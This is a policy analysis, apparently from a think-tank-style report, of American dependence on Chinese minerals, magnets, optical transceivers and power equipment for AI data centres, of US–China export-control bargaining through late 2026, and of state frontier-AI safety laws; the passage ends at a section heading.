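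Japan made progress, but slowly. The USCC puts its dependence on China at 60 percent in 2025, while the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University puts it at about 70 percent of the country's rare-earth supply chain. One of Japan's most important investments was $250 million in the Australian company Lynas. In May 2025, Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, a heavy rare earth for magnets, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That was about 14 years after Japan began investing in rare-earth projects abroad.

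The Chinese government also learned from the smuggling that it did not fully control its exports, and by 2016 it had reduced the number of rare-earth producers from more than 100 to six. A second cut-off would probably allow less smuggling, so American companies may have a harder time than Japan's experience in 2010 suggests.

### Gallium since 2023

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023, banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension had little visible effect on gallium exports. Hart and Funaiole found that China's worldwide exports of unwrought gallium fell 94 percent in 2025 and had not recovered by May 2026. Prices stayed level inside China while rising sharply elsewhere, so the shortage was caused by export restrictions rather than a fall in production.

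American buyers still found gallium. Total US imports of the unwrought metal rose sharply in 2025, even though China's share fell below 5 percent, from about 38 percent in 2022. Most of the rest came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, and Hart and Funaiole think these countries probably recovered it from chip-factory scrap. That supply is limited because the scrap began as Chinese metal. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, said a lack of scrap was limiting its growth. Some Chinese sellers also evaded the controls by mislabelling gallium and sending it through third countries.

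AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, generally received permits to sell to Asia and Europe but had received none for gallium arsenide exports to the United States. An American laser factory can therefore lose its wafers while an Asian one keeps working and sells lasers to American data centres. Hart and Funaiole describe high prices and constrained suppliers but do not name an AI project that stopped for lack of gallium.

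China may be delaying licence approvals because its bureaucracy is overloaded, it worries about military use, it wants to favour Chinese makers of gallium-based chips, or it wants bargaining power. An overloaded bureaucracy becomes a less convincing explanation as the delay goes on.

### Rare earths and magnets since 2025

In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The effects came quickly because companies held little stock. Evenett (2026) notes in *Divide and Rule?* that some manufacturers had about a week's supply of magnets. Suzuki suspended production of one car model in Japan, and Indian carmakers reduced output.

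China's magnet exports recovered after negotiations, but not those to the United States. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Evenett compared China's exports in the six months from November 2025 with the same months in the previous four years. Worldwide magnet exports were 25 percent above the four-year average, and higher than in any of those years. Shipments to Japan were 50 percent above average, to the European Union 36 percent and to Southeast Asia 22 percent. Among the large buyers he studied, only the United States had magnet shipments below their range in the previous four years.

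Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) extends the record through the first half of 2026, and MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) covers August. A newer CSIS analysis, summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), covers American imports a year after the truce.

| Goods bound for the United States | Period and comparison | Change | Source |
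|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | April to December 2025, against the eight months before the controls | 17 tons, down from 333 | CSIS |
| Yttrium oxide | 2025, against 2024 | Down about 75% | Center on Global Energy Policy |
| Yttrium metal | November 2025 to April 2026 | None shipped | Evenett |
| Magnets | November 2025 to April 2026, against the four-year average | Down 9% | Evenett |
| Magnets | Year to April 2026, against the year before | Down 22% | Center on Global Energy Policy |
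| Magnets | 2026 to mid-year, against the 2022–2024 average | Down 20% | Semafor |
| Magnets | August 2026, against August 2025 | Down 13% | MiningMX |
| Rare earths | One year after the truce, against pre-restriction levels | Down nearly 75% | Newsroom America |

The figures differ mainly because they cover different goods. American companies lost much more of their supply of rare-earth materials than of finished magnets, which is less harmful to data centres than the reverse would have been. Many of the magnets data centres use arrive inside fans, pumps and disk drives, and manufacturers in other countries could buy plenty of Chinese magnets for these parts. Customs figures for magnets exclude those already inside equipment, so they are weak evidence of whether American data centres had a shortage.

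Yttrium is the more worrying case. CSIS reports that aerospace manufacturers, who use it in jet engine coatings, were rationing it and warning that they might have to pause production. The gas turbines that power some data centres need similar coatings. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, shipments of yttrium oxide began to recover in March 2026, but shipments of yttrium carbonate, which refiners use to make the oxide, did not.

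Observers disagree about how freely China now exports to the rest of the world. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, argues that exports of key materials remain well below normal despite the truce. Analysts at the research firm BMI, cited in The Northern Miner's *China's rare earths lead seen lasting post-summit*, think the same of the controlled rare earths. Evenett, by contrast, found no rare-earth metal whose worldwide exports had dropped below their earlier range. Exports of dysprosium metal had risen almost fivefold. His data exclude oxides and other compounds, which may explain much of the disagreement. They also exclude gallium, one of Teer's key materials. Magnets, at least, were plentiful outside the United States.

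Japan is another disputed case. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes new restrictions on Japan from January 2026, while Evenett sees no sign in the data to April that China cut off Japanese buyers. Both could be right, because a country's total imports can rise while particular companies lose their supplies, and China blacklisted 20 Japanese companies in February.

### Optical parts and power equipment

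China has not yet restricted exports of optical transceivers, so the best evidence comes from an American proposal. In August 2026, analysts considered what would happen if the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new Chinese models. A Chinese export ban would remove many of the same modules. A month later, Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* that the modules had avoided the American restrictions.

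Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Western manufacturers could not take over the volume of the two largest Chinese suppliers within 12 to 24 months. They lack the cleanrooms, the automated packaging lines and the experience of making the newest modules with few defects. Counterpoint expects that a shortage could leave expensive chips idle and delay new clusters by several quarters. A two-quarter delay to the illustrative $10 billion cluster would cost its owner $1.25 billion, at $625 million a quarter.

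The market researcher Cignal AI (2026) also expects that replacing Chinese suppliers would be slow. It attributes 34 percent of worldwide revenue from data-centre optical components in the first quarter of 2026 to Innolight alone, and estimates that more than 60 percent of Innolight's business is with American hyperscalers. Most of the best lasers come from outside China, so assembly and testing would be the hardest to replace. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that could take on some of the work, would need years to match the leading Chinese firms, and it already has more orders than it can fill.

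A Chinese cut-off could be worse than an American import ban because it could block components as well as finished modules. Cignal AI points out that much of the packaging and many of the substrates and simpler parts come from China. It adds that rare-earth controls could stop supplies of optical isolators, which keep reflected light from disturbing a laser. Western manufacturers would then be short of parts just as they tried to expand.

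Cutting off transceivers would also hurt China badly. Its leading transceiver makers earn more than 90 percent of their revenue from the fastest models abroad, mostly from American hyperscalers, and they need American signal-processing chips. The United States could not replace the transceivers, but it could halt much of China's production by withholding those chips. Cignal AI's claim that Washington has limited leverage and could not respond to a cut-off is therefore true only if responding means replacing the parts. Beijing has a stronger reason to keep exporting transceivers than gallium, which earns it very little.

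Electrical transformers were scarce before any Chinese restriction, and order backlogs had been growing since 2020. Losing Chinese units would lengthen the wait for everyone. Hyperscalers could pay more to get theirs sooner, which would shift some of the delay to electric utilities and other industries. Transformers already in service last for decades, so almost all the risk is to new construction.

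China would have difficulty cutting off circuit boards to the United States alone. It makes roughly half of the world's boards, and the USCC thinks losing them would probably shut down electronics manufacturing in several American industries. But most of the Chinese boards that Americans use arrive inside products from other countries, and the USCC sees practical barriers to keeping those boards from American buyers. To block them, China would also have to restrict manufacturers in those countries.

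### Stockpiles, price floors and new plants

For minor metals, stockpiles are the quickest protection, and they are cheap. Enough gallium for a year of American use would cost about $35 million at the record price, or 0.3 percent of the $12 billion planned for Project Vault, a new American reserve of strategic minerals. Yttrium would cost even less. Before the controls, the United States was importing about 500 tons a year from China, worth about $4.5 million at the average oxide price in 2025.

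Stockpiles need to be built before a shortage begins. Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases during a shortage could raise prices and leave even less for manufacturers. In June 2026, more than a year after the first rare-earth controls, the US Export-Import Bank was still preparing to close the first round of funding for Project Vault. Stockpiles also suit metals better than electronics. Cignal AI expects transceivers running at 3.2 terabits a second, twice as fast as a generation that is still new, to enter production in 2028, so a large reserve of today's transceivers would soon be out of date.

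Price floors address a different problem. Chinese producers can undercut a new refinery until it closes. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. Their oxides sold for an average of $69 in 2025, so the guarantee was worth about $41 a kilogram at that price. It seems to have reassured investors, since MP Materials later raised $1 billion from private lenders. The guarantee does nothing directly for gallium or yttrium, though price floors could work for them too.

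New plants will take longer. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American government commitments to rare earths, but much of the Export-Import Bank's support is in letters of intent, which are not yet loans. Mountain Pass produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, a third of what the country used. New American magnet capacity was due in the summer of 2026. CSIS expects MP Materials and Lynas to meet a considerable part of American defence needs by 2030, but is unsure whether they can meet commercial demand, especially for heavy rare earths. The Pentagon has also agreed to buy all the magnets from MP Materials' second factory for ten years, so suppliers to data centres would benefit only indirectly.

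Hart and Funaiole expect new gallium plants to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest. Yttrium could take longer. The Center on Global Energy Policy considers a Brazilian deposit the most credible new source in the near term, because yttrium should make up 42 percent of its full output. However, the deposit's owner has not decided whether to build a plant to separate the metals. Developing a newly discovered deposit takes even longer. Akimitsu cites estimates of a decade or more from discovery to first production, including four to five years for construction.

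Recycling helps most where factories produce clean scrap, as with gallium. Old magnets are harder to recover because they are small and scattered through many products, and recyclers collect fewer than 5 percent of them.

Teer argues that grants and guaranteed purchases for particular materials will not be enough, because China controls too many other materials and components. He wants the United States and its allies to align tariffs and procurement rules so that non-Chinese producers have a dependable market. His argument is strongest for materials like lanthanum, which China has not restricted but which sells for about $1 a kilogram, a price at which hardly anyone outside China can afford to refine it.

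### Shortages without coercion

China might also export less because its own industries need more. Red Line, which publishes research on geopolitics and AI, argues that electric cars and robots are raising Chinese demand for rare earths faster than refining capacity is growing. China exports what remains after domestic use, so exports can shrink quickly even while production rises.

Suppose China produces 100 units and uses 80, leaving 20 to export. If production grows by 5 percent a year and domestic demand by 11 percent, after four years production reaches 121.6 units and domestic demand 121.4, leaving almost nothing to export. The 11 percent falls within Red Line's high-risk scenario, in which Chinese demand grows by 10 to 12 percent a year and refining elsewhere lags far behind. If Chinese demand grows by 5 percent or less and refining elsewhere keeps pace, Red Line forecasts a temporary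 glut.

The trade data do not show a squeeze yet, and magnet exports set records in the first half of 2026. Beijing can also raise its production quotas, which would undo the result in the illustration. A squeeze might appear first in oxides and metals, because China earns more by turning them into magnets than by selling them directly. Foreign magnet factories would then struggle to get these materials while Chinese magnets remained easy to buy. This would hurt the new American plants more than the data centres.

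### Does the leverage wear out?

Each time China restricts a material, it gives buyers a reason to find another source. After the Busan truce, Herndon argued in *The Rare Earth Pause*, an essay for the Prospect Foundation in Taiwan, that China's leverage had peaked. He wrote that by November 2026 a cut-off would not hit "anywhere near as hard", because American and allied processing plants would have begun operating.

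The date has passed, and the prediction looks too optimistic. American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75 percent below their earlier level in November 2026, according to the CSIS analysis. Low imports alone do not prove that buyers are suffering, since some may have found other suppliers or learned to use less. But gallium had reached a record price that spring, and the main new gallium plants are not due until 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November China extended the suspension of its broader controls by only two months, so they could return in January.

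A longer timetable is easier to defend. *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that China's rare-earth advantage may begin to fade within four to ten years. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from above 90 percent to 60 percent over about 15 years, or roughly two percentage points a year. The IEA's projection for rare-earth refining implies a slightly slower decline of 1.5 points a year.

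Even that decline depends on governments continuing to pay for alternatives after a crisis ends. Japan did so after 2010, but most countries did not, and China's share of the world's strong magnets kept rising. The decline also depends on which buyers China cuts off. A general cut-off, like the one in April 2025, alarms every buyer. Since the truce, though, China has sent record quantities of magnets to Europe while sending fewer to the United States. Evenett thinks the uncertainty should still push all buyers to diversify, but a European manufacturer with full warehouses has less reason to pay extra for magnets made elsewhere, and new plants outside China need European customers.

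## How has the dependence already limited American policy?

The clearest limit so far has been on a September 2025 rule that extended the US Commerce Department's export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded with its broadest mineral controls yet, and six weeks later Washington suspended the rule, which remains on hold. The rest of the record is mixed. The Trump administration has held back a planned ban on Chinese optical transceivers, but it has banned new foreign-made drones and routers, and in November 2026 it tightened its chip controls during a trade truce.

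### The exchange of controls, 2023 to 2025

In October 2022 the United States stopped most sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. It then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers, and on 30 June 2023 the Dutch government published limits on exports of some of ASML's machines. Three days later China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Chinese officials said they were not targeting any country.

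Over the next two years China repeatedly announced mineral controls within days of an American step.

| American or allied step | Chinese step | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 3 |
| Tighter American controls on AI chips, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 |
| Blacklisting of 140 companies and limits on high-bandwidth memory, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, 3 December 2024 | 1 |
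| Extra 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals, 4 February 2025 | 0 |
| "Reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, 4 April 2025 | 2 |
| Ownership rule, 30 September 2025 | Rules reaching foreign-made goods, 9 October 2025 | 9 |

These gaps are too short for China to have drafted its rules from scratch. Officials probably had them ready and waited for an occasion to issue them, so the pairing explains when each control was imposed better than why. China may have wanted some of the controls anyway, for instance to learn who was buying its metals.

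The December 2024 ban was much harsher than licensing. It generally prohibited sales of the three metals and of superhard materials to the United States and required stricter checks on graphite, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A separate clause prohibited selling American military users any dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. The ban also barred companies in third countries from passing Chinese-made metal on to American buyers, so China was already trying to control goods after they left its territory.

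China's first three steps followed restrictions on chips and the machines that make them, while its steps in February and April 2025 followed tariffs. The April licence requirements for rare earths did the most damage to American supplies, and they were a response to a trade measure that had nothing to do with AI.

Chips soon became part of the bargaining all the same. In May 2025 the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and American officials expected rare-earth licences to follow quickly. When few came, Washington halted sales of chip-design software and some aircraft parts to China. It lifted those restrictions in early July, after China promised at talks in London to approve more rare-earth exports. That month it also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the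 administration had made the chip part of the deal over rare-earth magnets.

### How China copied American methods

Most of China's earlier controls applied to goods leaving China. The rules of 9 October 2025, which were closely modeled on American rules, also applied to goods that foreign companies made elsewhere. China added controls on some industrial diamonds in the same round of announcements, according to AsiaOne.

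China modeled its content threshold for rare earths on American export law, which covers a foreign-made product if controlled American parts exceed a certain share of its value, usually 25 percent for goods going to China. China set its threshold at 0.1 percent. At those thresholds, a $1 million product would fall under the American rule once it contained more than $250,000 of controlled American parts, and under the Chinese rule once it contained $1,000 of controlled Chinese material. The Chinese threshold was extreme but had a precedent, since Washington had lowered its own to zero for certain chipmaking machines in December 2024.

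Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over some goods that contain no American parts but were made with American technology or tools. Washington used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. China's version covered rare-earth products that foreign companies made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making. A refinery in Malaysia or a magnet factory in Europe could have needed Beijing's permission to sell its output, even if none of its ore came from China. Such plants are meant to reduce dependence on China, but some rely on Chinese know-how.

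China also copied the ownership test, saying it would generally refuse licences to foreign companies on its own blacklists and to any subsidiary in which they held at least 50 percent. Chinese officials would decide case by case on rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, close to the threshold in the 2022 US chip controls. They would do the same for rare earths used in research on AI with potential military uses, which made AI one of the few fields the rules mentioned by name.

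The two countries still differed greatly in how they could enforce such rules. The United States can fine a foreign company, cut it off from American technology or restrict its access to dollars. China's main sanction would be to refuse further supplies, which would deter a magnet buyer much more than a company that uses no Chinese minerals.

### The American ownership rule

The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Before September 2025, the restrictions generally did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until American officials noticed and listed it too.

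The new rule, often called the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together held at least 50 percent. If one listed firm owned 30 percent of a supplier and another owned 20 percent, the supplier was covered. The test also applied down a chain of ownership. If a listed firm owned half of company A, and company A owned half of company B, then B was covered too, even though the listed firm's share of B's profits was only a quarter. The rule also covered some companies outside China, including Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the list.

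The rule required exporters to check who owned a buyer, and who owned those owners, as well as the buyer's name. For China, it added a large and uncertain number of companies to the blacklist at once, while the two governments were negotiating.

### The truce and its extensions

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause the newest measures for a year. China suspended the October rules and, separately, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States suspended the ownership rule from 10 November. Beyond export controls, the United States halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and China agreed to buy American soybeans.

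A year later both sides extended the pause, but only for two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the ownership rule on hold until 10 January 2027. The notice does not withdraw the rule, and the bureau says it will consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. The bureau filed the notice on 5 November, four days before China announced its own extension, so the two governments probably agreed on the terms beforehand.

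On 9 November China extended its suspension of several trade restrictions. AsiaOne reported that the October rules would stay suspended until 10 January while the two sides negotiated a more lasting trade deal. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) that exporters could keep applying for licences to sell dual-use goods to 16 American organisations that China had blacklisted in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) described a similar reprieve for 11 other American firms, which would otherwise be unable to trade with China or make new investments there. On 24 November China extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027.

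| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licensing of gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States (2024) | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use sales to American military users (2024) | In force |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
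| Chinese rules of October 2025, including those on foreign-made goods | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| American ownership rule (September 2025) | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | In force, and tighter since November 2026 |

The suspended measures will return on those dates unless the governments act again. Even if they never return, China keeps the licensing systems behind the shortages of gallium and yttrium. Its officials can delay individual applications without formally breaking the truce.

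### The transceiver ban

On 4 August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. According to Gulf Times' version of the story, *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), officials feared that Chinese companies could use the transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt American data centres. They hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year, with immediate effect. The sources added that the FCC might still change or drop the plan.

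The FCC can do this because most electronic devices need its authorisation to be sold in the United States. It also keeps a "Covered List" of equipment and companies that it considers a security risk. Equipment on the list cannot get a new authorisation, but models that already have one can usually stay on sale. Hendel and Desrochers (2026) reported in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* that officials were considering adding transceivers to the list.

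The industry objected quickly. On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group for technology companies, wrote to the FCC asking it not to list transceivers. A few weeks after the Reuters story, Microsoft and a handful of other firms met officials from the National Security Council and the White House science office. The meetings became public only in November, in *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), another Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne. Microsoft had 35 American data centres under construction and 134 more planned.

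The companies argued that a ban would slow data-centre construction and so damage the American lead over China in AI. John Miller of the lobby group said many cloud companies had already bought their AI chips, which could sit unused without transceivers to connect them. The companies had a reason to exaggerate, since a ban would raise their costs. But Counterpoint Research and Cignal AI, neither of which runs data centres, also expected replacing the Chinese suppliers to be slow.

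In September the FCC completed a new equipment authorisation rule that left out transceivers. The rule tightened the requirements for some equipment connected with companies on the Covered List, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026), a Korean report based on the *South China Morning Post*. The industry was relieved, but the omission is weak evidence that the FCC had given up on restricting transceivers, because it could still add them to the Covered List in a separate decision.

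Two of Reuters's sources said in November that officials were considering a narrower ban, on modules that carry at least 3.2 terabits a second. Morgan Stanley, which had described this option to its clients in October, expects production of such modules to increase only in 2028 and widespread installation in 2029. A ban published in December 2026 would therefore affect few purchases for more than a year, which would give Western manufacturers time to expand. It would also give Beijing less to complain about in the short run, because Chinese companies could keep selling the modules that provide their current revenue.

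Some members of Congress want faster action. In September a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems, though commercial data centres could still use them. The Republican-led House committee on China wants the FCC to go further. It points out that the Pentagon has put Zhongji Innolight, the largest supplier, on its list of companies linked to the Chinese military. By the time of the November report, the FCC had published no ban and said nothing publicly about transceivers.

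### Restrictions that went ahead

The administration was less cautious about other equipment. Hendel and Desrochers list recent import bans on foreign-made drones, routers, advanced humanoid robots and a type of power equipment used in solar projects. The bans on robots and power equipment came in late July 2026, well into the truce and about ten weeks after Trump's state visit to Beijing.

Dependence alone does not explain why these bans went ahead and the transceiver ban did not. Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones at least as clearly as the market for transceivers, and many American police forces and farmers use these drones. But a shortage of transceivers would do more damage, because a farmer who cannot buy the newest drone can keep flying the old one, while a company that cannot buy transceivers may have to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Transceiver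 buyers are also among the richest companies in the world and could get a meeting at the White House within weeks.

The order on electrical equipment is a closer comparison, because it too concerns Chinese goods that data centres need. On 26 August 2026, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, roughly the high-voltage grid and the power stations that feed it. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) warns of hidden access routes in foreign equipment and says a trade disruption could cut off supplies. It also lists AI and data centres among the reasons the country now depends more on reliable electricity.

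The order covers a wide range of equipment, including substation transformers, large batteries, gas turbines, circuit breakers and backup generators. It applies to suppliers connected with the 24 countries under an American arms embargo. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) points out that most of these countries sell little to the American power industry. China is the main exception.

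The order, which some headlines called a ban, prohibits only transactions that the energy secretary has found to be both connected with a covered supplier and an undue risk. *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm White & Case, concludes that nothing changes until the Energy Department issues regulations and makes specific decisions. The regulations are due by 24 December 2026 and can apply to any purchase begun after 26 August, so a company that orders a Chinese transformer now risks being forbidden to install it.

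The order lets the department avoid a shortage by licensing purchases, approving certain suppliers in advance or allowing equipment under conditions. Before it orders anyone to remove installed equipment, the department must consider whether secure replacements are available. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) reports that the department asked companies in September about American manufacturing capacity, replacement options and which equipment the order should cover. The order excludes local distribution, so it may not cover much of the electrical equipment inside a data centre, but it might cover a large site's own high-voltage substation.

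Industry groups supported the aim of a secure grid but objected that Trump's order banning foreign grid components judges equipment by its origin rather than its capabilities. They said this threatened investment (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). A transformer with no remote connection, for example, gives a saboteur fewer opportunities than an internet-connected inverter from the same country.

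Trump issued a similar order in May 2020, but the Energy Department used it for only one prohibition. Biden suspended the order soon after taking office, and the department withdrew the prohibition in April 2021. The new order may last longer because other agencies have taken similar action. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, compares the order with the FCC's action on inverters and robots and with Commerce Department rules on internet-connected cars.

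### Is Chinese leverage the cause?

Some analysts conclude from the truce that the United States can no longer tighten its chip controls, because China would respond by withholding minerals. Others reply that Washington has kept adopting controls, and that when it held back, it often had other reasons, such as selling chips or getting better tariff terms.

A simple model helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a government adopts a new control only if

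B > D + pR,

where B is the benefit it expects, D is the direct cost to its own economy, p is the probability that China retaliates and R is the damage if it does. With B = 10, D = 3 and R = 20, the government goes ahead as long as it puts the chance of retaliation below 35 percent. If it holds back, the reason could be a high pR, which is what people usually mean by Chinese leverage. But it could also be a high D, or a B that was low from the start.

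The transceiver case looks mostly like a high D. A ban would leave American data centres short of parts even if Beijing did not respond, which was the companies' main argument. Dependence on China limited American policy here without China needing to make a threat. The 3.2-terabit threshold fits this reading, because it would reduce D almost to zero for at least the first year. It would also reduce the risk of retaliation, so the choice of threshold does not show which worry counted for more.

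The ownership rule is better evidence of leverage. Its benefits and direct costs can hardly have changed much between 30 September and 10 November 2025, but the expected damage from retaliation rose when China showed on 9 October how far it was prepared to go. Even so, the suspension was part of a larger bargain that included tariffs and soybeans, and Trump plainly wanted a successful meeting with Xi. China also made a comparable concession, which returned both countries roughly to where they had been in early September, with the older American chip controls still in place. Chinese leverage stopped an expansion of American controls, a much smaller effect than forcing Washington to dismantle them.

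The H20 decision comes closer to a forced retreat, since the administration lifted a restriction it had imposed only three months earlier, and Lutnick linked the decision to magnets. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, and in August 2025 the company agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Some officials also argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Soon after the approval, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, which would be strange if Beijing had used its leverage to get the chip. In December 2025, after China had suspended its October rules and the immediate threat had receded, Trump approved sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25 percent share of the revenue. Revenue and a belief in exports explain that second decision better than fear does, and they probably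 contributed to the first.

The strongest evidence against a Chinese veto is that Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026 while it still depended on Chinese minerals. The Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published on 15 November, less than a week after the truce extension. The rule took effect on 19 November, and five days later China extended its pause on the gallium ban anyway. China may yet retaliate in January, or it may have decided that the truce was worth more than a response.

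The announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes export controls. The treasury secretary led the 2025 trade talks with China, so officials who knew the risk of retaliation well seem to have accepted it. Domestic politics may have favored the rule despite pressure from Beijing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that observers expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's record on chip smuggling.

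This evidence is consistent with a weaker claim about leverage, that China may affect which controls Washington chooses and how publicly it announces them. Zhou (2026) makes this argument in *Small Agency, Big Reach*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, drawing on an article from a Chinese institute. After the ownership rule nearly ended the trade talks, Zhou argues, the White House came to prefer the FCC, which attracts less attention than the Commerce Department. The FCC restricts a whole category of foreign-made goods without naming China, then exempts suppliers it trusts. Zhou names rare earths and optical modules as supplies that Washington is trying not to endanger.

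This fits the bans on drones, routers and robots, but it fits less well with the Commerce Department's supposed silence, which ended nine days after the newsletter appeared. The newsletter's account of White House thinking is also third-hand, from American officials through the press and the institute. The FCC was restricting Chinese companies before China had any mineral controls to threaten. Under its previous chairwoman, a Democrat, it revoked the American authorisations of two Chinese telephone companies and, in 2022, limited approvals of Chinese equipment.

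China introduced its rare-earth licences in response to US tariffs, and Washington then had to bargain to regain access to the minerals. If Washington held back on chip controls partly to secure that access, its restraint resulted from the tariff policy as much as from the dependence. Without the tariffs, it might have been able to tighten chip controls with less resistance, although China's responses in 2023 and 2024 show that chip controls alone could provoke Beijing.

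Public records also leave out rules that officials dropped before anyone outside government heard of them. If fear of China mainly stops rules at that stage, the published cases understate its effect. They could also overstate it, because an official who never wanted a strict control can blame China for its absence.

The Energy Department's rules on power equipment may provide a better test. They are due on 24 December, 17 days before the ownership rule and China's October rules are both set to return. If the department publishes on time but exempts equipment that American buyers cannot get elsewhere, the direct harm from a shortage is probably the main constraint. A delay until after a trade deal would point more towards fear of retaliation, though government departments also miss deadlines for unrelated reasons.

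## Can the United States regulate its own AI companies if China does not?

The United States can enforce safety rules on its own AI companies without buying anything from China. Competition is a more serious obstacle, because if a rule slows American developers while Chinese ones keep going, Congress may repeal it or never pass it. The severity of this problem depends heavily on the rule. Reporting an accident takes a company a few days, while a long pause could use up the whole American lead.

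### Where Chinese supplies come in

Some safety rules would lower American demand for Chinese goods. A company that had to build data centres more slowly would order fewer transceivers and transformers, and any stockpiles it held would last longer. A rule about how companies use their existing chips might leave demand unchanged, since companies could still serve customers with chips they were barred from using for research.

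Chinese supplies would matter only if the Chinese government wanted to punish an American safety rule or take advantage of it. It has little reason to punish one, since requiring OpenAI to test its models costs Chinese companies nothing, but taking advantage is more plausible. If American developers led by five months and a safety rule delayed them by three, a parts shortage that delayed them another three months would put Chinese developers ahead. Without the rule, the same shortage would leave American developers two months ahead. China would still lose sales and risk retaliation, as it would if it cut off supplies for any other reason.

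Some proposals combine safety rules with trade controls, which would give Beijing a clearer motive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does this in his plan to slow AI development. He restates the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), under which the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### The state laws

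Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, so developers' main legal duties come from three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by the news site The Paypers, these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Publicity and the threat of repeat penalties will therefore probably influence companies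 more than the first fine.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of these laws limits how fast a company may build a stronger model. Their main burdens are staff time and disclosure, and a company can write an incident report while it trains its next model.

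### Proposals to slow development

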